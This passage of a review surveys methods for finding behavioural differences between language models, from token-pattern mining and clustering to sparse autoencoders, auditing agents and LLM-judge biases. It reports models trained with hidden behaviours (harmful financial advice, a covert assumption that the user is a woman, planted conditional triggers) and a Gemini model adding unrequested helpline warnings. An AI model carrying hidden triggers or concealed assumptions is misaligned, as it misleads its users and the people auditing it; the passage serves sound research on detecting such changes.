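Hedderich and colleagues next used Spotlight on prompts from an existing set of opinion questions. Each prompt gives a statement, such as that older people have a higher status than the young, and asks whether it is true or false. The original prompts also told the model to answer in one word without explaining. The researchers removed this instruction and put 500 of the questions to Llama 2 in three formats. The formats differed only in details that should not matter: a line break between the parts of the prompt, a double bar (||) in its place, or an extra space.

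| Format | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 201 | 296 | 3 |
| Double bar | 28 | 462 | 10 |
| Extra space | 273 | 219 | 8 |

Llama 2 rejected 92% of the statements with the double bar, 59% with the line break and 44% with the extra space. A researcher who used only the double bar would have concluded that the model disagrees with almost all of them.

Premise reported this shift as the patterns {True} and {False}, which one-word answers would have been enough to reveal. It also found changes in how the model explained its answers. With the double bar, 23% of the answers copied the bar. With the extra space, 12% had a caveat that began with "However" and included a request to note something, compared with 3% with the line break and 1% with the double bar. "I think" appeared in 83 of the answers to prompts with an extra space and in 5 of those to prompts with a line break.

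The same collection includes personas, which are short descriptions of a person whose viewpoint the model should adopt. Hedderich and colleagues compared a "conservative", an "open" and an "agreeable" persona on three statements, with 500 answers for each combination of persona and statement. Many of the differences were predictable. On the statement that a person's gender is "frozen in time", {traditional, roles} occurred in 181 of the conservative persona's answers and 7 of the agreeable one's. Other differences were less predictable. For example, {biological, sex, typically} occurred in 123 of the open persona's answers and only 15 of the conservative one's, although biological sex might seem a conservative theme. On a statement about people who complain of discrimination, the conservative persona called the statement partially true in about a fifth of its answers instead of choosing between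 true and false.

The most useful discovery was a rare failure in which the model misunderstood its role. Premise found the pattern {You, you, believe} in 41 of the agreeable persona's answers about gender and in none of the conservative persona's. When the researchers read these answers, they found that the model had told the reader what the reader believes instead of answering as the agreeable person.

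This failure affected 8% of the answers, so it would have been easy to miss. Someone who read ten answers at random would have had a 43% chance of seeing no examples, and might have dismissed a single one as a fluke. But Premise only found that some words were unusually common. "You believe" would be normal in a horoscope, so it took a person who knew the instructions to see that the answers were wrong.

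### Doctors and farmers

Hedderich and colleagues also studied short stories, starting with a prompt for a story about a doctor's day. They changed the prompt by naming the doctor Smith or Li, and the model by replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Premise reported patterns such as {He, he} and {She, she}, so the researchers counted the doctors' genders.

| Prompt | Women, Llama 2 | Women, Llama 3.1 |
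|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 360 of 492 (73%) | 422 of 492 (86%) |
| Dr. Smith | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 156 of 500 (31%) |
| Dr. Li | 220 of 500 (44%) | 393 of 500 (79%) |

Naming the doctor Smith changed the characters from mostly women to almost all men. The newer model wrote about more women with all three prompts, which reduced the imbalance for Smith but increased it for the unnamed doctor. Whether the upgrade looks like an improvement therefore depends on which of these two prompts is checked.

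Naming the doctor changed much more than the character's gender. In Llama 2's stories, Dr. Smith was often a general practitioner (239 stories, against 49 for the unnamed doctor) and often worked in a small town. Dr. Li was "brilliant" in 180 stories, compared with 7 for the unnamed doctor. A researcher who set out to measure gender bias would have counted pronouns and probably missed these differences.

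The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024, and changed the setting. "Maria" appeared in 205 of 500 stories about a doctor from Houston, but in only 4 about a doctor from New York. Hispanic and Latino people make up a larger share of Houston's population (44% against 28%), but the stories greatly exaggerated the difference. The weather also differed, with a sweltering summer in 152 Houston stories and a chilly autumn in 88 New York stories.

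When Hedderich and colleagues moved a farmer from Kansas to Kenya, the crops in the stories changed from golden wheat to maize and beans, a reasonable adaptation to the setting. The plots also changed. Rain appeared in 164 of the Kenyan stories and 62 of the Kansas ones. The Kenyan farmer often lacked rain, while the Kansas farmer more often faced a storm. The word "family" occurred in 50 Kenyan stories but only 3 Kansas ones. The researchers interpret this as a greater focus on family in the Kenyan stories, although 50 stories are only a tenth of the total.

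Changing the prompt sometimes changed the output in unrelated ways. The researchers asked in English for a story about a doctor, then made the same request in German with an instruction to write the story in English. A stormy night appeared in 15 of the stories from the English prompt and 336 of those from the German one. Other changes were ones a user would want. When the researchers asked for a summary of a scientific abstract for a layperson instead of a computer scientist, the model left out nearly all the technical scores and used words like "faster" and "better".

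Each of these comparisons uses a single pair of prompts, which limits how far the results generalize. The samples are large enough to rule out chance for the big differences. But the double bar showed how much a trivial change of format can matter, and the stories might be just as sensitive to such changes. Testing whether Llama 2 generally makes people named Smith male would require many prompts, with different professions and wordings.

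The smaller patterns also need to be checked on new stories, because Premise searched a huge number of combinations to find them. One of them, {drought, Undeterred, dug}, occurred in 15 Kenyan stories and no Kansas stories.

A few of the published results also contradict each other. The article's text gives 56% as the share of women among Llama 2's Dr. Lis, but this is the share of men. Hedderich (2025), in *Human-Centric Methods in NLP*, gives the correct counts, 280 men and 220 women. According to the text, cardiologists were also more common in the Houston stories, but the article's table of patterns lists them as more common in the New York stories. These look like write-up errors, and the outputs are public, so anyone can recount them.

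### Oatmeal and Juma

New model versions produced the strangest results. After an upgrade from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, the share of stories about Dr. Li that mentioned oatmeal for breakfast rose from 0% to 61%, and the share that used the phrase "positive impact" fell from 78% to 0%. A benchmark probably wouldn't test for oatmeal, and a reader would have no reason to object to it in a single story, but an author using the model to write a collection would want to know that it appeared in most of them.

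The upgrade also changed the names of the Kenyan farmers. With the older model, the more common names each appeared in 10% to 16% of the stories, and many others were rarer, some appearing only once in 500 stories. With the newer model, over 60% of the stories were about a farmer named Juma. Hedderich and colleagues call this a drastic loss of diversity and consider it more problematic than the oatmeal.

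However, GPT-4o-mini's stories about Kansas were almost as repetitive. "Farmer Joe" appeared in 280 of the 500 (56%). The published comparisons don't include Kansas stories from the older model, so it is unclear whether the upgrade reduced diversity more for Kenyan names than for American ones. The upgrade may have made the model more repetitive everywhere, which would be a fault but not cultural bias.

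*Token Signatures of Code* (2026) found equally unexpected differences in computer code. The researchers collected 1,000 solutions to each of 22 programming tasks from each of two models. They trained a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of simple tests, to tell the two models' solutions apart by how often each token occurred. In one comparison, the token "exist_ok" was almost enough to do this. It is a Python option that prevents an error when a program tries to create a folder that already exists. The researchers read the lines of code that contained it and confirmed that the two models create folders in different ways. As with the doctors, the token showed where to look, but someone who could read the code had to explain the difference.

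### Did the patterns help people?

Hedderich and colleagues ran a user study to test how useful the patterns were. They recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and excluded three, including one who had submitted a chatbot's answer. The participants compared two groups of ten short texts about a doctor, and two more about a harvest. Each pair of groups had one planted difference. For half of the comparisons, participants also saw a token pattern, either {her} for the doctors or {maize, beans} for the harvest. Someone who didn't know which participants had seen a pattern then marked the answers.

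Without the patterns, success rates were under 60% for the doctors' gender and 25% for the crops. The patterns raised both significantly, with a larger improvement for the crops. With about 23 people in each condition, the reported significance level (p < 0.01) implies that roughly 60% or more of those who saw {maize, beans} found the difference.

Participants also seemed to work faster with a pattern. Their average time fell from 301 to 207 seconds for the harvest and from 208 to 171 for the doctors, although individual times varied widely. They found the task significantly easier, but did not report significantly less effort or more confidence.

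Patterns were much less effective at stopping people from seeing differences that weren't there. The share of participants who reported false differences in the harvest texts, such as the size of the farm or the use of machinery, only fell from 54% to 43%, possibly because the researchers had told everyone that there might be several differences and hadn't said that the pattern covered all of them. Hedderich and colleagues suggest telling users when a program has found nothing else. That might help, but it could also mislead users, since Premise misses many rare differences and can't detect some kinds at all.

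The study is too simple to show that Spotlight works as a whole, and Hedderich has called it "very simplistic". The researchers chose the patterns and showed participants only one, which was always correct. A real user would get a list of patterns, some incomplete or trivial, and would have to decide which ones deserve attention. The participants also had little relevant experience, as 87% had never programmed and over 75% had never tried to improve a prompt. Professionals might do better with a list of patterns, or might need it less. Even when shown a correct pattern, such as {her} or {maize, beans}, some participants missed the difference.

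## How can clusters of outputs be turned into descriptions of behaviour?

In pattern mining, a person has to describe each difference, but in newer methods a language model writes the descriptions. The model can also give paraphrases the same description. For example, "she quit" and "he handed in his notice" share no tokens, but both could be described as "the doctor resigns". A program can then group the descriptions that mean the same thing and count them. Researchers call this kind of automatic search "model diffing" when it compares two models or two versions of one model.

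### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues gave two models the same prompts and collected one answer from each. Their program then worked in four steps:

1. A language model read each prompt with its two answers and listed the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. The program replaced the models' names with a neutral placeholder, turned each listed difference into an embedding, and grouped nearby embeddings into clusters.
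3. A language model read the differences in each cluster and summarised them as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program looked up which model each difference had originally named and attributed the hypothesis to the model named more often. If that model accounted for less than 65% of the cluster, the program dropped the hypothesis.

The placeholder prevents a misleading result. Suppose the language model labels model A more verbose on 52 prompts and model B more verbose on 48. If the descriptions included the models' names, they might form two clusters, and each would look like strong evidence for a difference. With the placeholder in place of the names, all 100 can fall into one cluster, which the program drops because neither model is consistently more verbose.

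Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ somehow, so step 1 would produce a long list even if both answers came from the same model. The 65% rule removes most of the large clusters that arise this way but lets many small ones through. If each difference were equally likely to be attributed to either model, a cluster of 100 would pass less than 1% of the time, but a cluster of ten would pass about a third of the time. The hypotheses therefore still need to be tested on held-out data.

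### K-means and HDBSCAN

The clustering algorithm in step 2 affects how many hypotheses the program produces and which differences it ignores. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an example with one number per description is enough to show how two common algorithms work. Suppose seven descriptions have the embeddings 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30.

K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. It picks k starting centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose the items are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30, and k = 2. With starting centres at 3 and 10, k-means settles on {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 30}. With starting centres at 1 and 30, it settles on {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12} and {30}. So the result can depend on the starting centres. K-means also assigns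 every item to a cluster, even an outlier like 30.

HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. The user sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. The algorithm links items within a certain distance of each other, then gradually shrinks that distance so that large groups break into smaller ones. It treats pieces below the minimum size as noise and keeps the groups that hold together best as the distance shrinks. Given the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30 and a minimum size of three, it finds the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} and leaves 30 out.

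Kempf and colleagues compressed each embedding to 30 numbers, then clustered the results with HDBSCAN, which can leave points unclustered. This seems sensible for model diffing, since many of the listed differences will concern a single pair of answers and belong in no cluster. K-means would force each of these into a cluster and make that cluster's summary vaguer. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used k-means with k = 10 for one of its comparisons, which produces ten clusters however many ways the models differ.

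But HDBSCAN can discard rare behaviour that matters. If a model gives dangerous advice in 8 of 1,000 answers and the minimum cluster size is ten, the algorithm will treat all eight descriptions as noise or absorb them into a broader cluster. Lowering the minimum would keep them, but it would also produce more clusters that repeat each other or arose by chance.

### Choosing the embedding and the prompts

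An embedding places texts with similar meaning close together, but texts can be similar in many ways. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* shows this with 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. With ordinary embeddings, the solutions clustered by subject: time and distance, money, and counting objects. They still clustered by subject when the researchers used an embedding model that accepts instructions and told it to focus on the style of reasoning. The researchers then used embeddings made of nameable features and kept only the features related to step-by-step reasoning. This time, the clusters reflected how the solutions were written. One contained solutions with words like "First" and "Then", and another contained solutions with "so" and "since".

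Clustering whole answers may reveal much more about the prompts than about the model. Clustering descriptions of how paired answers differ mostly avoids this, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

The prompts matter even more, since they determine what the models write about. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models using 36 prompts that mention no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the markers that normally show a model where the user's turn begins and ends. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote literary texts most often (9.1%), and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Religious content made up 4.6% of the outputs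 from DeepSeek's models but less than 0.05% of those from GPT-OSS.

When Kwon and Zou put the chat template back, the models often replied briefly, asking what the user wanted. So the topics a model drifts towards without a template may never appear in ordinary use. They also don't show what the model is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its outputs, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal benchmarks.

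The main findings stayed the same when the analysis was repeated with other embedding models and with other language models to label the topics. Large differences in topic probably show up with most reasonable embedding models, but differences in style may not, as the maths solutions show.

### From collections of texts to "vibes"

Researchers developed these methods to compare any two collections of texts, including the outputs of two models. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used one language model, the proposer, to suggest differences and another, the verifier, to check them. The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-3, could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so they showed it five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They repeated this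 with different texts to get 60 hypotheses. The verifier then read 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and judged which text in each pair fitted each hypothesis better.

The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of collections for which people had already written a description. They counted a success if one of the method's top five descriptions was the same as or close to a human one.

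| Method | Successes (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 |
| With a verifier | 17 |
| With a verifier and extra training for the proposer | 33 |
| The same with the largest GPT-3 | 41 |

In 10 of the 41 successes, the description was only close. The increase from 4 to 17 came from checking, since the proposer was the same in both cases. The method also revealed that a popular dataset for detecting subjective writing consisted of film reviews and plot summaries, which many researchers using the dataset hadn't realised.

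Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also told the proposer what the user wanted to know, for example how the side effects of two drugs differ. They reserved half of each collection for testing, and defined the validity of a hypothesis h as

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over texts in A − average of T(h, x) over texts in B

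T(h, x) is how certain a reader is, from 0 to 1, that h is true of the text x. If 30% of the patients who took drug A clearly mention paranoia and 10% of those who took drug B do, the validity is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

A valid hypothesis can still be useless. If collection A contains the essays with higher marks, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1, but it won't help anyone who wants to know how the essays differ in style. Stating the goal made the proposer suggest relevant hypotheses 31% more often. Even a valid and relevant hypothesis doesn't show what causes a difference. Patients on drug A may mention paranoia more because doctors prescribe the drug to different people, rather than because it causes paranoia.

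*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to pairs of answers from two language models. A "vibe" is an axis on which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly. OpenAI's GPT-4o read small batches of answers and proposed axes, and a program clustered similar ones. Two LLM judges then decided which answer in each pair was higher on each axis. The program removed axes on which the judges agreed too little or the models barely differed. It used the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer, and GPT-4o examined the incorrectly predicted pairs to propose missing axes.

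VibeCheck analysed conversations in which users had compared Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Users liked Llama about as much as the other two models, although it did worse on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The axes it found identified the model with 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten common differences. They were less useful for explaining why users liked Llama, because they predicted which answer the user preferred only about 60% of the time, no better than the ready-made list and not much better than chance.

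Another test compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers from ChatGPT and from humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues think the cause is a weakness in the model that proposed the differences. They also report that repeated runs can produce different vibes, so it makes sense to run such a method several times before relying on its list.

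### Telling models apart without explaining how they differ

Predicting which model wrote an answer is much easier than describing how the models' answers differ. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, and it identified the source of the remaining answers with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

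This shows that the models' answers differ systematically, but the number could come from a few habitual words or from deep differences in reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore altered the texts to see which clues the classifier needed:

- With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting.
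- Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered accuracy, so word choice alone carries much of the information.
- Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so the content must differ too.
- When the classifier saw only the first token of each answer, it was still right about half the time.

Any of several clues is enough to identify a model, so a correct prediction doesn't show which clues the classifier used. To describe the differences in words, Sun and colleagues had to ask language models to compare the answers. The resulting descriptions said that ChatGPT preferred detailed explanations and Claude was more concise and direct. These descriptions are plausible, but the classifier never used them, so its 97.1% accuracy doesn't confirm them. VibeCheck's 80% accuracy is lower and comes from different models and data, but it shows how well models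 can be told apart using only differences that someone has put into words.

Newer models may be harder to distinguish. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, found that models still cluster by family when compared using embeddings of their answers, but that the distances between families have shrunk over time. But models increasingly work as agents, which gives researchers more than a final answer to compare. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that two coding agents can produce the same correct fix while inspecting, editing and testing the code in different ways, which a method that reads only the finished code would miss.

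### Reading outputs with a sparse autoencoder

Instead of asking a language model to describe differences, researchers can examine what happens inside a model while it reads the texts. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list, x, into a much longer list, a, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

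a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while most entries of a are zero. The function σ can, for example, turn negative values into zeros. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many of them come to match something people can name, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features, and a feature fires on a token when its value is above zero.

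One model can be used to analyse texts that another model wrote. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses Llama 3.3 as a "reader" for texts from any model, including closed models whose internal activity outsiders can't see. Its sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features. For each feature, the program calculates the share of texts in each group that activate it at least once, then subtracts one share from the other. This is similar to comparing how often single tokens occur, except that a feature can represent a concept that many different words express.

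A language model labels each of the 200 features with the largest gaps by comparing ten passages in which the feature fires with ten in which it doesn't. It then summarises the features as at most ten hypotheses. In one experiment, the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025. An LLM judge confirmed that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often.

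The same features can link prompts to answers. In the training data for the open model Tulu 3, features for maths and lists in the prompt often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to say this, sometimes even in answers to coding questions.

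The researchers estimate that having a language model list differences costs two to eight times as much as their method. The savings are greatest when comparing many models, because the reader needs to process each answer only once. Their method also found larger differences on average than a language model alone. On two tests with known answers, it did worse than asking GPT-5 for the main difference at identifying film genres (0.75 against 0.90) and slightly better at identifying changes in tone (0.80 against 0.78).

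A sparse autoencoder can also show where one model predicts text better than another. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) represented each word in a collection of existing texts by its embedding and the probabilities that two models gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these representations and kept the features where the two models' probabilities clearly differed. When they compared two sizes of Llama 2, the larger model was better at predicting archaic spellings and informal dialogue. An average over all the texts would not have shown this. But the method needs the models' probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it measures how well a model predicts other people's writing, not what it writes itself.

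### Comparing the two approaches

Kempf and colleagues compared the language-model method with the sparse autoencoder method on the same answers. The 1,000 prompts for finding hypotheses and the 500 for testing them came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. For each hypothesis h and each held-out pair of answers t, a judge decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, without knowing which model was supposed to. Its verdict J(h, t) is 1 if it picked the expected model, −1 if it picked the other one, and 0 if the behaviour didn't apply. With n pairs,

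frequency f(h) = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

For example, the hypothesis about tables in the Gemini preview applied to 57 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the preview in 55 of them, an accuracy of 96.5%.

Earlier work often combined the two measures by subtracting the share of wrong verdicts from the share of right ones, which equals f × (2 × acc − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model then gets the same score, 0.1, as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare, serious fault, while the second is barely better than guessing.

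The first experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on risky financial advice, which also made it behave badly in other ways. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 pairs. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 17 right about one time in twenty, so the true accuracy could be well below 100%. The problem still matters despite its low frequency, because most WildChat prompts don't invite dangerous advice.

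Each method also described behaviour at a different level of abstraction. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1, for specific words or punctuation, to 5, for a broad tendency.

| Model | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Retrained Qwen | Autoencoder | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 3.3 |
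| Retrained Qwen | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview | Autoencoder | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in table code | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.3 |

Across the three experiments, the language-model method's average abstraction rating was between 3.8 and 4.3, and the autoencoder method's was between 2.4 and 3.5. The two methods were fairly similar in accuracy and frequency overall. The language-model method detected that the retrained Qwen's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which the autoencoder method missed. Only the autoencoder method explicitly reported that the Gemini preview used more mathematical notation.

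Specific descriptions are easier to check than abstract ones, though harder to understand. A program can count pipe characters, but it takes a reader to decide whether advice is harmful. Direct counts supported the two clearest findings about Gemini without relying on a judge. They confirmed the increase in tables and showed that answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Such counts are especially valuable because one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences, summarised them and judged the results, so it could miss the same things at every step.

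Not all of the Gemini hypotheses were as reliable. Those from the language-model method had an average accuracy of 63%, and those from the autoencoder method 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Many were probably too subtle or too dependent on the prompt to be of much use. The finding about tables is well supported, but it received the lowest possible rating for interestingness.

The third model, a version of Google's Gemma, was trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those prompts, with 200 answers from each model, a judge found the assumption in less than 7% of the answers and no significant difference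 from the original Gemma. A further test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

Better clustering couldn't have fixed this, because the answers contained almost nothing to cluster. More targeted prompts might help, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for. Another option is to compare the models' internal activity directly, which requires access to both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for models with different designs, and likewise presents its findings as a first step that needs careful validation.

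### Agents that search and test

A language model that chooses its own prompts doesn't depend on a fixed collection like WildChat. Google DeepMind built simple agents that investigate the differences between two models. Each agent starts from an everyday prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and then has up to ten turns to send new prompts to both models and get up to five answers to each. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence against this, and try to find prompts that contradict its own hypothesis. It then reports one difference or none.

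The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models. Among the findings that another language model picked out as most interesting were these:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused a request about weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the prompt mentioned it.
- When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash used both men and women, with varied names.
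- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with an invisible line break, even when told not to. This would be enough for a classifier to identify the model, but few users would care.

The story about the brave person shows the advantage of this approach. An agent that notices the name once can ask for ten more stories, while someone with a fixed set of prompts would have found the pattern only if the set happened to include enough similar requests.

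To test the agents' accuracy, the researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions. For example, one model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, and an agent worked out both the behaviour and the condition. In general, the agents were better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. They also did better than similar agents that could see only one of the two models, at least for subtle changes such as answers that were 10% longer, probably because noticing such a change requires knowing the usual length.

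When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. But an agent that forms and tests a hypothesis in the same run can easily become biased towards it, and with only a few samples per prompt, chance can strongly affect the results. Google DeepMind expects that using separate agents to form and test hypotheses would lead to fewer false reports. Pope and colleagues already separate the two steps.

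Testing explanations probably deserves more effort than proposing them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave language models descriptions of several strange behaviours whose causes other researchers had found with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. For every behaviour and every model, the known cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Somebody had already noticed and described each behaviour, so this doesn't mean that discovery is easy. But once a behaviour has been described, it is easy to list plausible explanations and hard to find out which one is true.

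The agents also failed to discover that Gemma assumes its user is a woman, although they could have asked it about weddings. Instead, they reported that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind blames the test model, whose training caused many changes more obvious than the intended one. This explanation is only partly convincing, because training a commercial model also causes many changes at once, and the most obvious may not be the most important. An agent that stops after its first confirmed difference will tend to report whatever is easiest to find. One remedy would be to give each new run a list of the differences already found and ask for others, as VibeCheck does.

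## How does an LLM judge work, and what biases does it have?

The prompt for an LLM judge contains a criterion and one or two texts to judge, usually along with the question they answer. It may also include a reference answer that the researcher knows to be right. For example, if two chatbots have explained how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the prompt might be:

> Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer gives safer and more useful advice. Ignore their order and length. Explain your choice in one sentence, then write A, B or "tie".

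This is pairwise judging, one of three common formats:

| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One answer and a scale from 1 to 10 | 7 |
| Pairwise | Two answers | A |
| Rubric | One answer and a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "says to blot, not rub" and "warns against bleach" | Yes, no |

Pairwise judging can pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows from 15 with 6 models to 190 with 20. Pointwise judging needs only one verdict per answer, but some judges give nearly everything the same score. A rubric makes it clear why an answer lost points, but it covers only the criteria its author thought of.

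Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 votes on models' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also tested judges for position bias, length bias and self-preference, three of the biases described below.

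Judges have since become much better at recognising correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested them on pairs in which one answer is objectively right, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored 57%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on the same benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96%. GPT-4o scored 67% in their test, so some of the improvement comes from differences in the prompt and scoring.

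### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with a person. Like accuracy, this can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each look for reckless advice in the same 100 answers:

| | Judge: reckless | Judge: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Person: reckless | 3 | 7 |
| Person: fine | 7 | 83 |

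They agree on 86 answers, which sounds good, but the judge missed seven of the ten reckless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The person and the judge each call 10% of the answers reckless, so by chance they would both say "reckless" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "fine" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). That makes p_e 0.82 and kappa (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that called every answer fine would agree with the person more often, 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

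People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when neither called a tie, while two people agreed 81% of the time. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it consistently picks the answer most people prefer. For example, if 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two random people will agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 90% of the time.

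Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute this gap to chance, but chance explains only part of it. Correcting 85% for chance gives a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement is a half, or 0.78 if it is a third. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the agreement figure but apparently include in kappa.

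With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in 2023, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement is a third, these rates give kappas of about 0.49 and 0.45. The 21 newer judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The best of them barely improved on GPT-4, probably because the people who labelled MT-Bench disagreed too much for any judge to do much better.

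On JudgeBench, where the labels are objective, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Their ranking also changed, and Llama 3.3 fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at spotting mistakes.

### Position bias

Researchers test for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depends on the order of the answers rather than their quality.

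Early judges often changed their verdict when the two answers they were comparing swapped places. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time.

Models from 2024 and 2025 still had trouble with close comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles at equal length and asked four judges to choose between the summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

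Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the answer in one position differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a difference of zero can still be inconsistent if it picks the first answer in half of the close calls and the second in the other half. The median judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items.

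A judge that is nearly unbiased on one task may be heavily biased on another. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from 50% by only 4 points. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected this model's verdict. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.
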